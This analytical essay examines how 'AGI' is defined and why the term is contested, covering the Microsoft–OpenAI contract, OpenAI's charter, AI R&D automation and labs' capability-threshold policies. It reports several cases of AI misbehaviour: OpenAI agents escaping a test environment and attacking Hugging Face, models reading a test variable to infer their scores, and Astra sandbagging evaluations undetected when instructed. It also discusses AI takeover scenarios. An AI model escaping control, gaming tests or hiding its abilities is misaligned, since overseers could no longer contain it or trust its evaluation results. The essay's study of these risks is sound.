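They compromised in October. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published, verification would end Microsoft's exclusive rights and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to it. Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. But it could keep using OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any that came after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to the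 technology. The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* pointed out that the companies did not say who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would apply.

On 27 February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The companies abandoned both on 27 April. Under the new terms, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive.

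| Version | Who could declare AGI | What a declaration would have changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's board | OpenAI could end Microsoft's access to its technology |
| 2023, as reported | OpenAI's board, once its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit | The same, though perhaps not before 2030 |
| October 2025, reaffirmed in February 2026 | OpenAI, if an expert panel agreed | Microsoft's exclusivity, revenue share and research rights would end |
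| April 2026 | Nobody | Nothing in the published terms |

When Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" that September, his words therefore did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have sent the question to the panel.

### Why the companies chose dates

Microsoft and OpenAI both cited flexibility, certainty and greater predictability as reasons in matching announcements. To illustrate the value of certainty with an invented figure, suppose OpenAI's payments were worth $5 billion a year. Under the October terms, OpenAI would have saved $15 billion if the panel recognised AGI at the end of 2027 instead of the end of 2030, and Microsoft would have lost the same amount. Both companies would therefore have had a strong reason to fight over the test for AGI, which neither had published.

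The October terms were also risky for OpenAI. The payments had no end date if the panel never recognised AGI, so slow progress could have been expensive. They now have a fixed end date and a cap, so each company knows roughly the most it can lose.

The immediate cause of the renegotiation, however, was OpenAI's plan to sell products through Amazon's cloud, which Microsoft feared would breach their contract, according to a report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. The difficulty of defining AGI was probably not what prompted it. OpenAI won the right to sell through any cloud provider, and Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models on its own cloud. An analyst quoted by Foley (2026), in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, thought that Microsoft was also reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working more with Anthropic.

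OpenAI may also have been thinking about outside investors, who would have found it hard to value a company whose obligations to its largest partner depended on a panel's view of AGI. Six weeks after the April deal, OpenAI filed confidentially for a share offering (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*).

### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI made another commitment that would apply once AGI was close, before anyone had built it. In its 2018 charter, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race that left no time for safety precautions. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

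Applying this to Anthropic in late 2026 would require someone to decide whether Anthropic is safety-conscious enough, which definition of AGI to use, and how likely Anthropic is to build it by 2028. Sam Altman said in an interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, according to the watchdog coalition Not For Private Gain (2026). If he was right, a rival with comparable models presumably had a better-than-even chance of building one within two years.

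But the promise applies only if the other project comes close "before we do", so OpenAI could answer that it is ahead. It can also escape the promise by choosing either a loose definition of AGI or a strict one. If Brockman is right that AGI is already here, and OpenAI built it, no rival can get there first and the promise has lapsed. If the standard for AGI is very high, the promise may not take effect for many years.

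A vague condition can still be binding. Courts regularly decide whether a driver took reasonable care, although no law gives a formula for it. They can do so because the judge is independent, earlier cases provide guidance and an injured person can sue. The charter has no equivalent of these safeguards: OpenAI decides for itself whether the condition has been met, and the rival has no obvious way to demand OpenAI's help.

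The attorneys general of California and Delaware do have some leverage, because they allowed OpenAI to restructure in 2025 on conditions that included adopting the charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. They can at least ask what OpenAI has done about the charter's promise. Without an agreed test, they would have trouble proving that OpenAI had broken it, except perhaps if OpenAI itself admitted that a careful rival was about to succeed.

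OpenAI's newer statement of principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), does not mention the promise. In it, Altman expects periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That is a weaker commitment, because companies can collaborate on safety while continuing to compete. Desmarais (2026) concluded in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI would no longer step aside. But OpenAI has not withdrawn the promise, and the charter was still on its website in September. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to say in its first annual report on its mission whether it remains committed to the promise and how it would carry it out.

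Another safeguard in OpenAI's original structure would have had its nonprofit govern AGI once the company developed it. The 2025 restructuring dropped that provision but kept the promise to stop and assist, according to Not For Private Gain.

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed a different approach in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argue that competition drives progress but that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on those limits and to have safeguards in place before each step up in capability. Under this plan, no company would have to stand aside for another. But the labs would still need an agreed way to measure each step, so they would repeatedly face the problem that the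 charter left unsolved.

### Who gains from the word

The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI won't sell shares to the public in 2026. It still intends to do so eventually, and investors will presumably pay more for a company they believe has built AGI. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which sells AI chips. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang says AGI doesn't really matter* reports that he said on an earnings call shortly before his September post, "For many tasks, we could say that we've already achieved AGI". He left out "for many tasks" in the post.

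People who doubt that AGI exists can have interests too. In February 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed the idea of a company awarding itself an AGI milestone as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" (quoted in Landymore, *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*). At the time, Microsoft's contract with OpenAI gave it a financial reason to hope that OpenAI would not declare AGI. Gary Marcus has argued for years that language models are not enough for AGI, and he has a bet with Miles Brundage that partly depends on his being right. Conceding that AGI had arrived would do some damage to his reputation.

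These interests are poor predictors of what people will say. Until April 2026, OpenAI stood to gain from a declaration, but it never formally announced one. In August 2025, Altman called AGI "not a super useful term", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless*.

If someone has an interest in a claim, their unsupported word deserves less weight, though the claim may still be true. The interest matters much less when other people can check the evidence. ARC Prize did its own testing to produce GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, so the scores are just as informative whatever Huang says about AGI. Marcus's examples of failures can also be judged regardless of his interests, since anyone can try them on a newer model.

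### The case that the label matters

One argument for caring about the label is that it attracts attention. Few voters or legislators will follow scores on a dozen benchmarks, but many have heard of AGI, and a claim that it has arrived can lead them to ask what a company has built and who controls it.

That is an advantage, but the attention may come too late. On 21 July 2026, six weeks before Astra's launch, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment. About 700 AI agents had taken part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they stole internal credentials and copied private code. Not For Private Gain used the incident to press the attorneys general for closer oversight, without having to show that the models were AGI. Anyone waiting for the AGI label before paying attention would have missed this incident. The word can still help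 people get a hearing, provided they have something more specific to discuss there.

The label could also serve as an agreed trigger for commitments. Companies and governments may find it easier to promise restraint while AGI seems distant and nobody knows who will be ahead. OpenAI made its charter promise in 2018, when it was a small nonprofit with much less to lose by standing aside. With a single well-known milestone, companies and governments can make promises before they know which technical measures will matter.

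The Microsoft agreement is some evidence against this idea. Two companies with expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake rewrote their trigger repeatedly, then removed it. The evidence is limited because OpenAI never invoked the clause, so nobody found out whether the panel would have worked. A trigger might work better with an independent judge and a published test, such as the ten tasks in Marcus and Brundage's bet. But the parties could then write the test into their agreement and leave out the word "AGI". Lawmakers have found other triggers. Under California's SB 53, for example, OpenAI faces penalties if it fails to follow its own safety framework, whether or not anyone has declared AGI.

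The third argument is that if companies call today's systems AGI and nothing terrible happens, people may conclude that AGI is harmless and ignore warnings about much stronger systems also called AGI. The TechRadar column on Huang's remark opens with a joke that Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, has "missed another appointment". In a milder example, Altman writes in his statement of principles that OpenAI's past nervousness about releasing GPT-2, an early language model, was a "misplaced worry". He may be right about GPT-2, but its harmlessness doesn't show that a model able to break into other companies' computers is safe.

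This is a good reason not to use the label carelessly. But if companies reserve it for stronger systems, people may assume that anything short of AGI is safe. The attack on Hugging Face shows how dangerous that assumption could be. Companies can reduce both risks by saying what a system could do and what kept it from causing harm. "It ran for a year without incident, but it could not send money or reach the internet" gives people much less reason to relax about the next model than "AGI has been here for a year".

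## Do the large changes come at AGI or at more specific capabilities?

People argue over whether AGI has arrived partly because they expect its arrival to change the world quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, the computer scientists who describe AI as normal technology, reject this expectation in *AGI is not a milestone* (2025). They argue that when a company announces AGI, businesses, governments and safety researchers have no reason to do anything differently. Others agree that AGI is the wrong thing to watch for, but think some more specific abilities, such as doing AI research without human help, could change events very quickly.

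### The case against a milestone

Narayanan and Kapoor contrast AGI with the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a goal that nobody could mistake, since a bomb either explodes or doesn't, and reaching it had immediate effects on the war and on relations between countries. Many people expect AGI to be just as obvious and just as sudden. The argument that it won't be sudden goes roughly as follows:

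1. A system's capability (the tasks it can do correctly) is different from its impact (what changes in the world because of it).
2. Impact depends on adoption, which is slow. Companies have to build products, retrain staff and reorganise, and governments have to write laws. With electricity, computing and the internet, this took decades.
3. Risk depends on power, meaning a system's ability to change its surroundings, and people decide how much power to give a system.
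4. AI can help with AI research, but research has other bottlenecks, so AGI need not lead quickly to superintelligence.
5. No level of capability therefore brings sudden change by itself, whether or not people call it AGI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also think people will be able to identify AGI only in retrospect, once they have seen its effects. If AGI is defined economically, nobody can test for it in a laboratory, because whether AI outperforms people at their jobs depends partly on what society lets it do. For example, an AI can't replace a medical researcher unless people allow it to run large experiments on patients, and Narayanan and Kapoor think people shouldn't and won't allow this.

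### Slow adoption and fast harm

Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the claim that adoption is slow. Microsoft found that the share of the world's working-age population using AI rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter, according to R&D World. At that pace, it would take more than five years to reach half. Even then, many users might only ask a chatbot the occasional question, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor are talking about companies that have rebuilt their work around AI. Epoch AI's tests suggest one reason for the delay, since an employer can't hand a job over to a model that meets only 65% of the requirements.

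In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Cotra and Narayanan debated how much protection this delay gives. Narayanan expected AI to learn to handle unusual cases mostly by doing real tasks inside organisations, which takes time. He also thought that how much harm mistakes could do explained why agents worked for some tasks and not others. An agent that writes a poor research summary does little damage, but one that buys the wrong thing costs its user money.

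Ajeya Cotra replied that they were asking different questions. The most cautious hospitals and law firms will determine when AI takes over the last job. She wanted to know where the first explosive consequences would appear, and people who use AI for harm don't wait for regulators or customers to accept it.

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports her point, since OpenAI's agents could do damage without any other company adopting them. Slow adoption is a good reason to expect most of AI's benefits, and most job losses, to come gradually, but it offers much less protection against harm that a single user or runaway system can cause.

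AI companies are another exception, because they can use a new model in their own research as soon as they have trained it. Cotra worries that they will apply AI mainly to AI research, so that outsiders see little change for a few years and then a great deal at once. Narayanan thinks this is unlikely, because he expects models to learn much of what they need from ordinary use. So far, the companies have released new models often, but the OpenAI model that produced the proposed Navier–Stokes proof was internal and stronger than Astra.

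### Power that nobody granted

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability from power using a description of "powerful AI" by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei's list includes proving unsolved theorems and writing very good novels, which are capabilities. It also includes ordering materials, directing experiments and giving people instructions. An AI can do those things only if it has accounts, money or authority, which someone normally has to provide. Narayanan and Kapoor think regulation can reinforce companies' own business reasons for overseeing AI.

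The distinction between capability and power is useful because a model that can't send money is much less dangerous than the same model with access to a company's bank account. But people don't always get to decide how much power a system has. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their test environment even though OpenAI never meant them to. More capable systems will probably be better at escaping, so greater capability can give a system power that nobody chose to give it.

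Narayanan seems to accept part of this. He told Cotra that we should assume every model will be capable of escaping and reproducing itself, and that safety shouldn't depend on this being difficult. He would rather let people build defences against weak models and strengthen those defences as the models improve. Cotra doubts that this will be enough if powerful AI systems can coordinate against human control, because people couldn't then rely on some systems to keep the others in check.

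Competition also limits people's choices. Cotra describes a world in which human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because a company that ignored its AI's advice would lose to rivals that followed theirs. Narayanan agreed that business was heading that way but expected the change to take decades. He compared it to companies' dependence on the internet, but the AIs Cotra describes would in effect make managers' decisions, an important difference from the internet, which only carries them.

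### Does copying make the human level special?

One good reason to treat human-level AI as a milestone is that its owner can copy it. A company that builds an AI as capable as a brilliant engineer can run as many copies as its chips allow.

*From AGI to ASI*, a June 2026 report by Google DeepMind researchers, examines this possibility. According to Sensemaker's *After AGI*, the report defines AGI as roughly the general ability of one person. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system, or a collection of systems, that outperforms large, well-coordinated groups of experts in almost every field. 新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026) describes one of the report's scenarios, which starts with 1,000 copies of a human-level AI. If the number grows tenfold each year, there will be 100 million copies after five years. If those copies share what they learn and think a hundred times as fast as people, the collection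 could be a superintelligence, even if the underlying model never got smarter.

The timing depends heavily on the growth rate. If the number of copies only tripled each year, it would take more than ten years to reach 100 million. Copies of one model also tend to fail at the same things, so 100 million of them would be less useful than 100 million people with different strengths.

Companies can copy a model long before it matches a person at everything. The many agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need to be good at managing a year-long project. Generality makes copying more powerful, because copies of a general system could fill every role in an organisation. But copying multiplies whatever a system can already do, so specific capabilities also deserve attention before AGI arrives.

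### The feedback loop in AI research

The specific capability people most often expect to change the pace of events is AI R&D automation, in which AI does the research and engineering that produces more capable AI. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI is increasingly integral to research at the leading AI companies, and that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming. Under full automation, better AI would speed up research, which would produce still better AI. People call the extreme version of this feedback loop an intelligence explosion.

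Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI can improve itself very fast, but they admit they could be wrong. They accept that some effects could then be sudden, even though most of the economy would still adopt AI slowly, so they want early warning systems for self-improvement. They also point out that definitions of AGI don't capture this ability, so a system could be AGI and still be far from improving itself, or be close to improving itself without being AGI. Although they reject AGI as a milestone, they therefore allow that self-improvement could be one.

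AI can speed up writing and debugging code, tuning a model's settings and generating training data more easily than it can speed up experiments. To find out whether a new training method works, researchers usually have to train a model with it, which can occupy scarce chips for days, however quickly AI wrote the code. Narayanan and Kapoor add that some abilities may require data from people or from the physical world. They also think researchers tend to focus on popular ideas and neglect the ones that would lead to breakthroughs. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes a similar bottleneck in science generally, where agents may produce many ideas that somebody has to validate.

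Suppose a research project takes 100 days. Researchers spend 40 days writing and debugging code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. The numbers are invented to illustrate how much these limits matter when AI speeds up only part of the process.

| What AI changes | Coding | Experiments | Decisions | Total days | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
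| Nothing | 40 | 40 | 20 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Coding is 10 times as fast | 4 | 40 | 20 | 64 | 1.6 |
| Coding is 100 times as fast | 0.4 | 40 | 20 | 60.4 | 1.7 |
| Coding and decisions are 10 times as fast | 4 | 40 | 2 | 46 | 2.2 |
| The same, and experiments take half as long | 4 | 20 | 2 | 26 | 3.8 |

Making coding ten times as fast makes the whole project only 1.6 times as fast. Another tenfold improvement in coding saves less than four days. In general, if AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*). This factor stays below 1 ÷ (1 − *p*) however large *s* becomes, and that limit is about 1.7 when AI speeds up only the coding.

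AI can get past this limit by reducing the time that experiments take, either by choosing more informative experiments or by making each one need less computing power. In METR's tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did well at making a small language model train faster, which suggests that reducing the computing power needed is realistic. Choosing more informative experiments depends on research judgement, where AI has been weaker but is improving. An AI that can choose experiments well could therefore speed up research far more than one that writes code even faster.

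A single speed-up is not enough to keep the loop accelerating, because research also gets harder as people use up the easier ideas. Suppose the first round of improvements takes 12 months, and each round produces AI that doubles the speed of research. If each round needs 1.5 times as much work as the one before, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so the loop accelerates. But if each round needs three times as much work as the one before, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so the loop slows down.

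The loop therefore accelerates only if research speeds up faster than its problems get harder. The 100-day project shows why repeated doublings are difficult. Faster coding gives one substantial gain and then very little, so AI has to take over another part of the process before research can speed up much again. More chips would help with experiments, but companies can't build chip factories and power stations as quickly as they can copy software.

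### What companies and forecasters found in late 2026

Recent evidence is mixed on whether this loop has started. In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI was automating some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. FutureSearch notes that Argon's documentation lists Google's two critical capability levels for AI research, automation and acceleration, as not reached.

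Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. He described recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026) reports that he also credited it with faster Gemini releases, but did not claim that the process runs on its own.

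Both statements could be true. AI can do a large share of the research without accelerating progress if the remaining problems are getting harder. Progress might then look steady only because AI is preventing a slowdown. The October report was also about Argon, whereas Kavukcuoglu spoke after Google had released three more Gemini 4 models. Google also had a reason to reassure readers of a safety report that there was no runaway loop, and to impress an interview's audience with some self-improvement.

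The faster launches are weak evidence of faster progress by themselves, because a company can divide the same progress into more releases. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) counted four models in seven weeks and found that the fourth, Neon, scored only one point above Gemini 4 Carbon on its general index. Neon was also about 17% cheaper per task and took about 40% less time, so it improved mainly in efficiency. Carbon's gain had been much larger, at nine points over Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' October article *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. However, Google designed the models to make different trade-offs between speed and depth, so the gap between two of them is a poor measure of how fast research is going.

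The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI is already speeding up one lab's research. This was the group's main reason for sharply shortening its forecasts in November. The estimate is compatible with Google's finding, since one lab could be ahead of another. But it is hard to separate the effect of AI from the effect of extra money and chips. Decrypt reports that Google credited Argon's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. An outside forecaster might easily have credited it to AI.

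The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the "automated coder", one milestone in the group's forecasts, as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Reaching it would be a dramatic change for software engineers, but the company could still have to wait for experiments. In the example above, even perfect coding would only cut the 100-day project to 60 days.

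Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that better evidence is scarce because most existing data come from capability benchmarks, which may not reflect how much research AI is automating. Benchmarks also leave out some of the most important consequences, such as whether AI speeds up capabilities work more than safety work, and whether people can still oversee research as it accelerates. The paper proposes metrics for the extent of automation and for these effects.

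Cotra suggested gathering more direct evidence from experiments on productivity inside AI companies and records of how their staff use AI. Narayanan said it would substantially change his views if this evidence showed companies letting AI lead teams, handle procurement and move large amounts of money. Google's code changes don't yet fit that description, since people were still involved in most of them. The evidence from late 2026 shows that AI has automated a great deal of coding, but not how much faster research as a whole has become.

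### Milestones that could replace AGI

Helen Toner thinks people use the term "AGI" for two purposes. Some mean that AI can still improve a lot, and she suggests they simply say so. Others are predicting that life will change once AI reaches a certain point, and she suggests they name that point and explain why it would trigger the change.

Hendrycks and colleagues name several such points by defining six types of AI besides AGI. They note that some strategically important types could arrive before or after AGI. The last column of the table describes how each type relates to AGI as they define it.

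| Type | What it can do | Relation to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic AI | Engineer and produce new pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Could come first, since it needs expertise in one field |
| Cyberwarfare AI | Plan and carry out complex attacks on infrastructure such as power grids | Could come first, for the same reason |
| Self-Sustaining AI | Operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence | Could come first, though it would need good long-term memory |
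| Recursive AI | Do all of AI R&D without people and produce much more advanced AI | Could come first, since research may not need every human ability |
| Superintelligence | Greatly exceed people in virtually all domains | Would include nearly everything AGI requires |
| Replacement AI | Do almost all tasks better and more cheaply, including physical ones | Would probably come later, since AGI needs no physical skills |

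Toner's own list has four milestones. Fully automated AI R&D could lead to an intelligence explosion. AI as adaptable as people could cause massive, irrecoverable job loss. Self-sufficient AI could dispense with people, because it would no longer need them to supply energy, chips or anything else. And if AI became conscious, or deserved moral consideration for some other reason, people would have to radically change how they treat it.

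The milestone about adaptability conflicts with Narayanan and Kapoor's view of jobs. They expect people to move to tasks that AI can't yet do as the value of automated tasks falls. This works only while people can learn the new tasks before AI does. If AI learned new work as quickly and cheaply as a person, there might be no tasks left for people to move to. That kind of AI would also come close to meeting François Chollet's standard for general intelligence, so at least one meaning of AGI may mark a real turning point. Slow adoption could still spread the job losses over many years.

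In Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter she edits, Cotra proposes the most demanding milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems and supporting machinery that could keep making more copies of the AI indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The AI would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and chips, construct buildings to house them, and operate robots that repair power stations and data centres. This is much harder than what Hendrycks and colleagues call Self-Sustaining AI. A program that earned money online and rented its own servers might qualify as Self-Sustaining, but it would shut down soon after the power company's staff stopped working.

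Whether AI reaches Cotra's milestone depends on deployment as well as ability. People might continue to run power stations themselves even if AI could run every one. Cotra regards this as an advantage of the definition, because she expects AI companies and chip makers to automate as fast as they can. Anyone who expects slower automation disagrees with her about the future, and the word "AGI" would hide that disagreement. She thinks AI will more likely than not reach the milestone within ten years, and she suspects that many people who say AGI is already here would find that forecast crazy.

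Cotra chose the milestone because she studies whether AI could take over the world. An AI that killed everyone before it could survive without people would also destroy itself. But AI could take control earlier, by manipulating or coercing people into doing the physical work it still needed. She therefore warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safety measures in place. She also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody can tell whether it could replace the few people still working. Her milestone is a good subject for forecasts, but a warning would be of little use by the time everyone agreed that AI had reached it.

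### Dangers that arrived while people argued about AGI

Security researchers already divide their work by capability. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, tested models released up to October 2025 in several security-related domains, including cyberattacks, for its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It could measure how well a model attacks computers without deciding whether the model was generally intelligent.

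In 2025, OpenAI also treated ChatGPT agent, a product that could use a computer on its user's behalf, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, and turned on additional safeguards. "High" means a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and acted as a precaution. But it had to take the possibility seriously in the same year that GPT-5 fell far short of AGI on Hendrycks and colleagues' score.

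The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive security, in the results OpenAI used. It scored 39.0% on a version rebuilt with security flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. The drop suggests that the perfect score overstated Astra's ability, perhaps because the older flaws were easier or appeared in its training data.

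For an attacker, however, a 39% success rate could be enough, because attackers can usually try again after a failure and may need only one success. A burglar who could open 39% of the locks in a city would be a serious problem. Unreliability keeps AI out of many jobs and makes people reluctant to call it AGI, but it is much less of an obstacle to using AI for attacks.

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and fix flaws first. In 2025, Narayanan saw no evidence that AI was shifting the balance towards attackers, and he pointed out that someone who finds one flaw may still face several other layers of defence. He wanted regular contests between automated attackers and defenders, like the Cyber Grand Challenge that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran about a decade earlier. A single attack, such as the one on Hugging Face, can't show which side is gaining overall.

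Narayanan was more worried about pandemics, and thought the world was badly prepared for them even without AI. Cotra asked him to imagine a trial showing that AI could guide random high-school students through making smallpox. He would have preferred tighter controls on the materials they needed, and he hoped earlier tests would give some warning. But he could see the case for some kind of pause in AI development if the evidence was compelling and a pause would keep the ability away from attackers. Neither asked whether the AI in the trial would count as AGI.

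## Do precautions tied to capabilities work better than waiting for AGI?

Cotra's imagined smallpox trial could serve as what AI companies call a capability threshold. A company names a harmful ability in advance, tests new models for it, and must put certain safeguards in place before developing or releasing a model that has it. In September 2026, OpenAI released the first model it had placed at its highest level of danger, so there is now some evidence of how such rules work under pressure.

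### How a threshold works

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, attacking computers, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI chose abilities that it could measure and that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Each ability has two thresholds. If a model reaches "High", meaning it makes an existing danger significantly worse, OpenAI must have safeguards ready before releasing it. Safeguards are also required during development if the model reaches "Critical", meaning it creates a new kind of danger.

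OpenAI starts with automated tests, each with a score set in advance that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since an attacker might find a way around refusals. If the results are unclear, experts can investigate further. An internal Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. The group makes recommendations to OpenAI's leaders, who decide what to do and are overseen by a board committee.

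Other companies' policies are similar to OpenAI's. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to halt development if a dangerous ability appears before the protections are ready, and to test models in ways that don't underestimate their abilities.

### Cyberattacks under three policies

A model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for cyberattacks if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. It reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. It also qualifies as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

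Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version, a model reaches the cyber level if it helps attackers with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale. Google also sets a lower alert threshold, which should give it time to prepare. Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the cyber alert in 2025 without reaching the level. Google's level depends on how much harm a model would add, whereas OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on what the model can do alone. A model that made thousands of ordinary criminals more productive could therefore reach Google's level but remain far below OpenAI's Critical threshold.

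Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, introduced AI Safety Levels modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. The versions in force in 2025 had firm thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and AI research, but listed cyber operations only as an area to investigate. Under the three companies' 2025 policies, the same hacking ability could halt development at OpenAI, prompt a review of safeguards at Google, and have no fixed consequence at Anthropic.

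### How OpenAI classified Astra

OpenAI anticipated that its models would reach its cyber risk thresholds. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a hacking exercise in August 2025 and that a successor scored 76% in November. By then, OpenAI was planning as though every new model might reach the High threshold. It released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, and by 1 September it had decided that Astra had reached it.

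Besides benchmark scores, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes an experiment in which experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and told it to break in, without offering any ideas of their own. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also found a way to gain full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user's account. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a target with all its defences in place.

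A sceptic could argue that this falls short of the definition. OpenAI requires success against "many" well-protected systems but described only two in detail, and Irregular's result suggests that "well-protected" covers a wide range. OpenAI chose caution despite this doubt, but its precautions had drawbacks. Its safeguards against misuse at first restricted Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) points out that the limits also block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to fix their own systems. Monitoring also takes computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that it uses about 20% as much as the activity being monitored.

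It is less clear that OpenAI followed its own rule. In the 2025 framework, it had not worked out what protections a Critical model would need, and it promised to halt further development until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, but smaller-scale work on Astra continued under stricter controls. On 18 August it was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

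OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, two days before the launch, explains what protections a model like Astra needs and concludes that Astra has them. Even if the controls that OpenAI announced on 7 August are generously counted as the missing standard, the company wrote the standard, applied it and concluded that Astra met it in less than four weeks. There was also a dispute in mid-August about who was doing this work. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

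### What the tests can miss

A threshold is only as reliable as the tests for it, and some of Astra's results depended on how OpenAI scored them. One test has 60 questions about the hands-on knowledge needed to make a biological weapon, with a warning score of 80%. Astra scored 63%, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. OpenAI used this more cautious interpretation and treated Astra as High in biology.

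Choosing a test's warning score can be as hard as marking the answers. OpenAI acknowledged that this was difficult for each of its three new tests of Critical ability in biology, and it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It also retired an older test after noticing that some versions of the model had used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many answers were right.

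Astra's rating for AI self-improvement was also a close call. OpenAI placed it below High, although the model solved 78% of a set of real bugs from OpenAI's experiments that had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. A model is rated High in this category if it helps as much as giving every researcher a capable engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a model that fixes most such bugs is already that useful.

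A model could also hide what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra managed to underperform on tests without being caught when OpenAI instructed it to. This is not evidence that Astra underperforms without being asked, but it weakens one reason for trusting low scores. Testers had expected that reading a model's written reasoning would show them when it was holding back.

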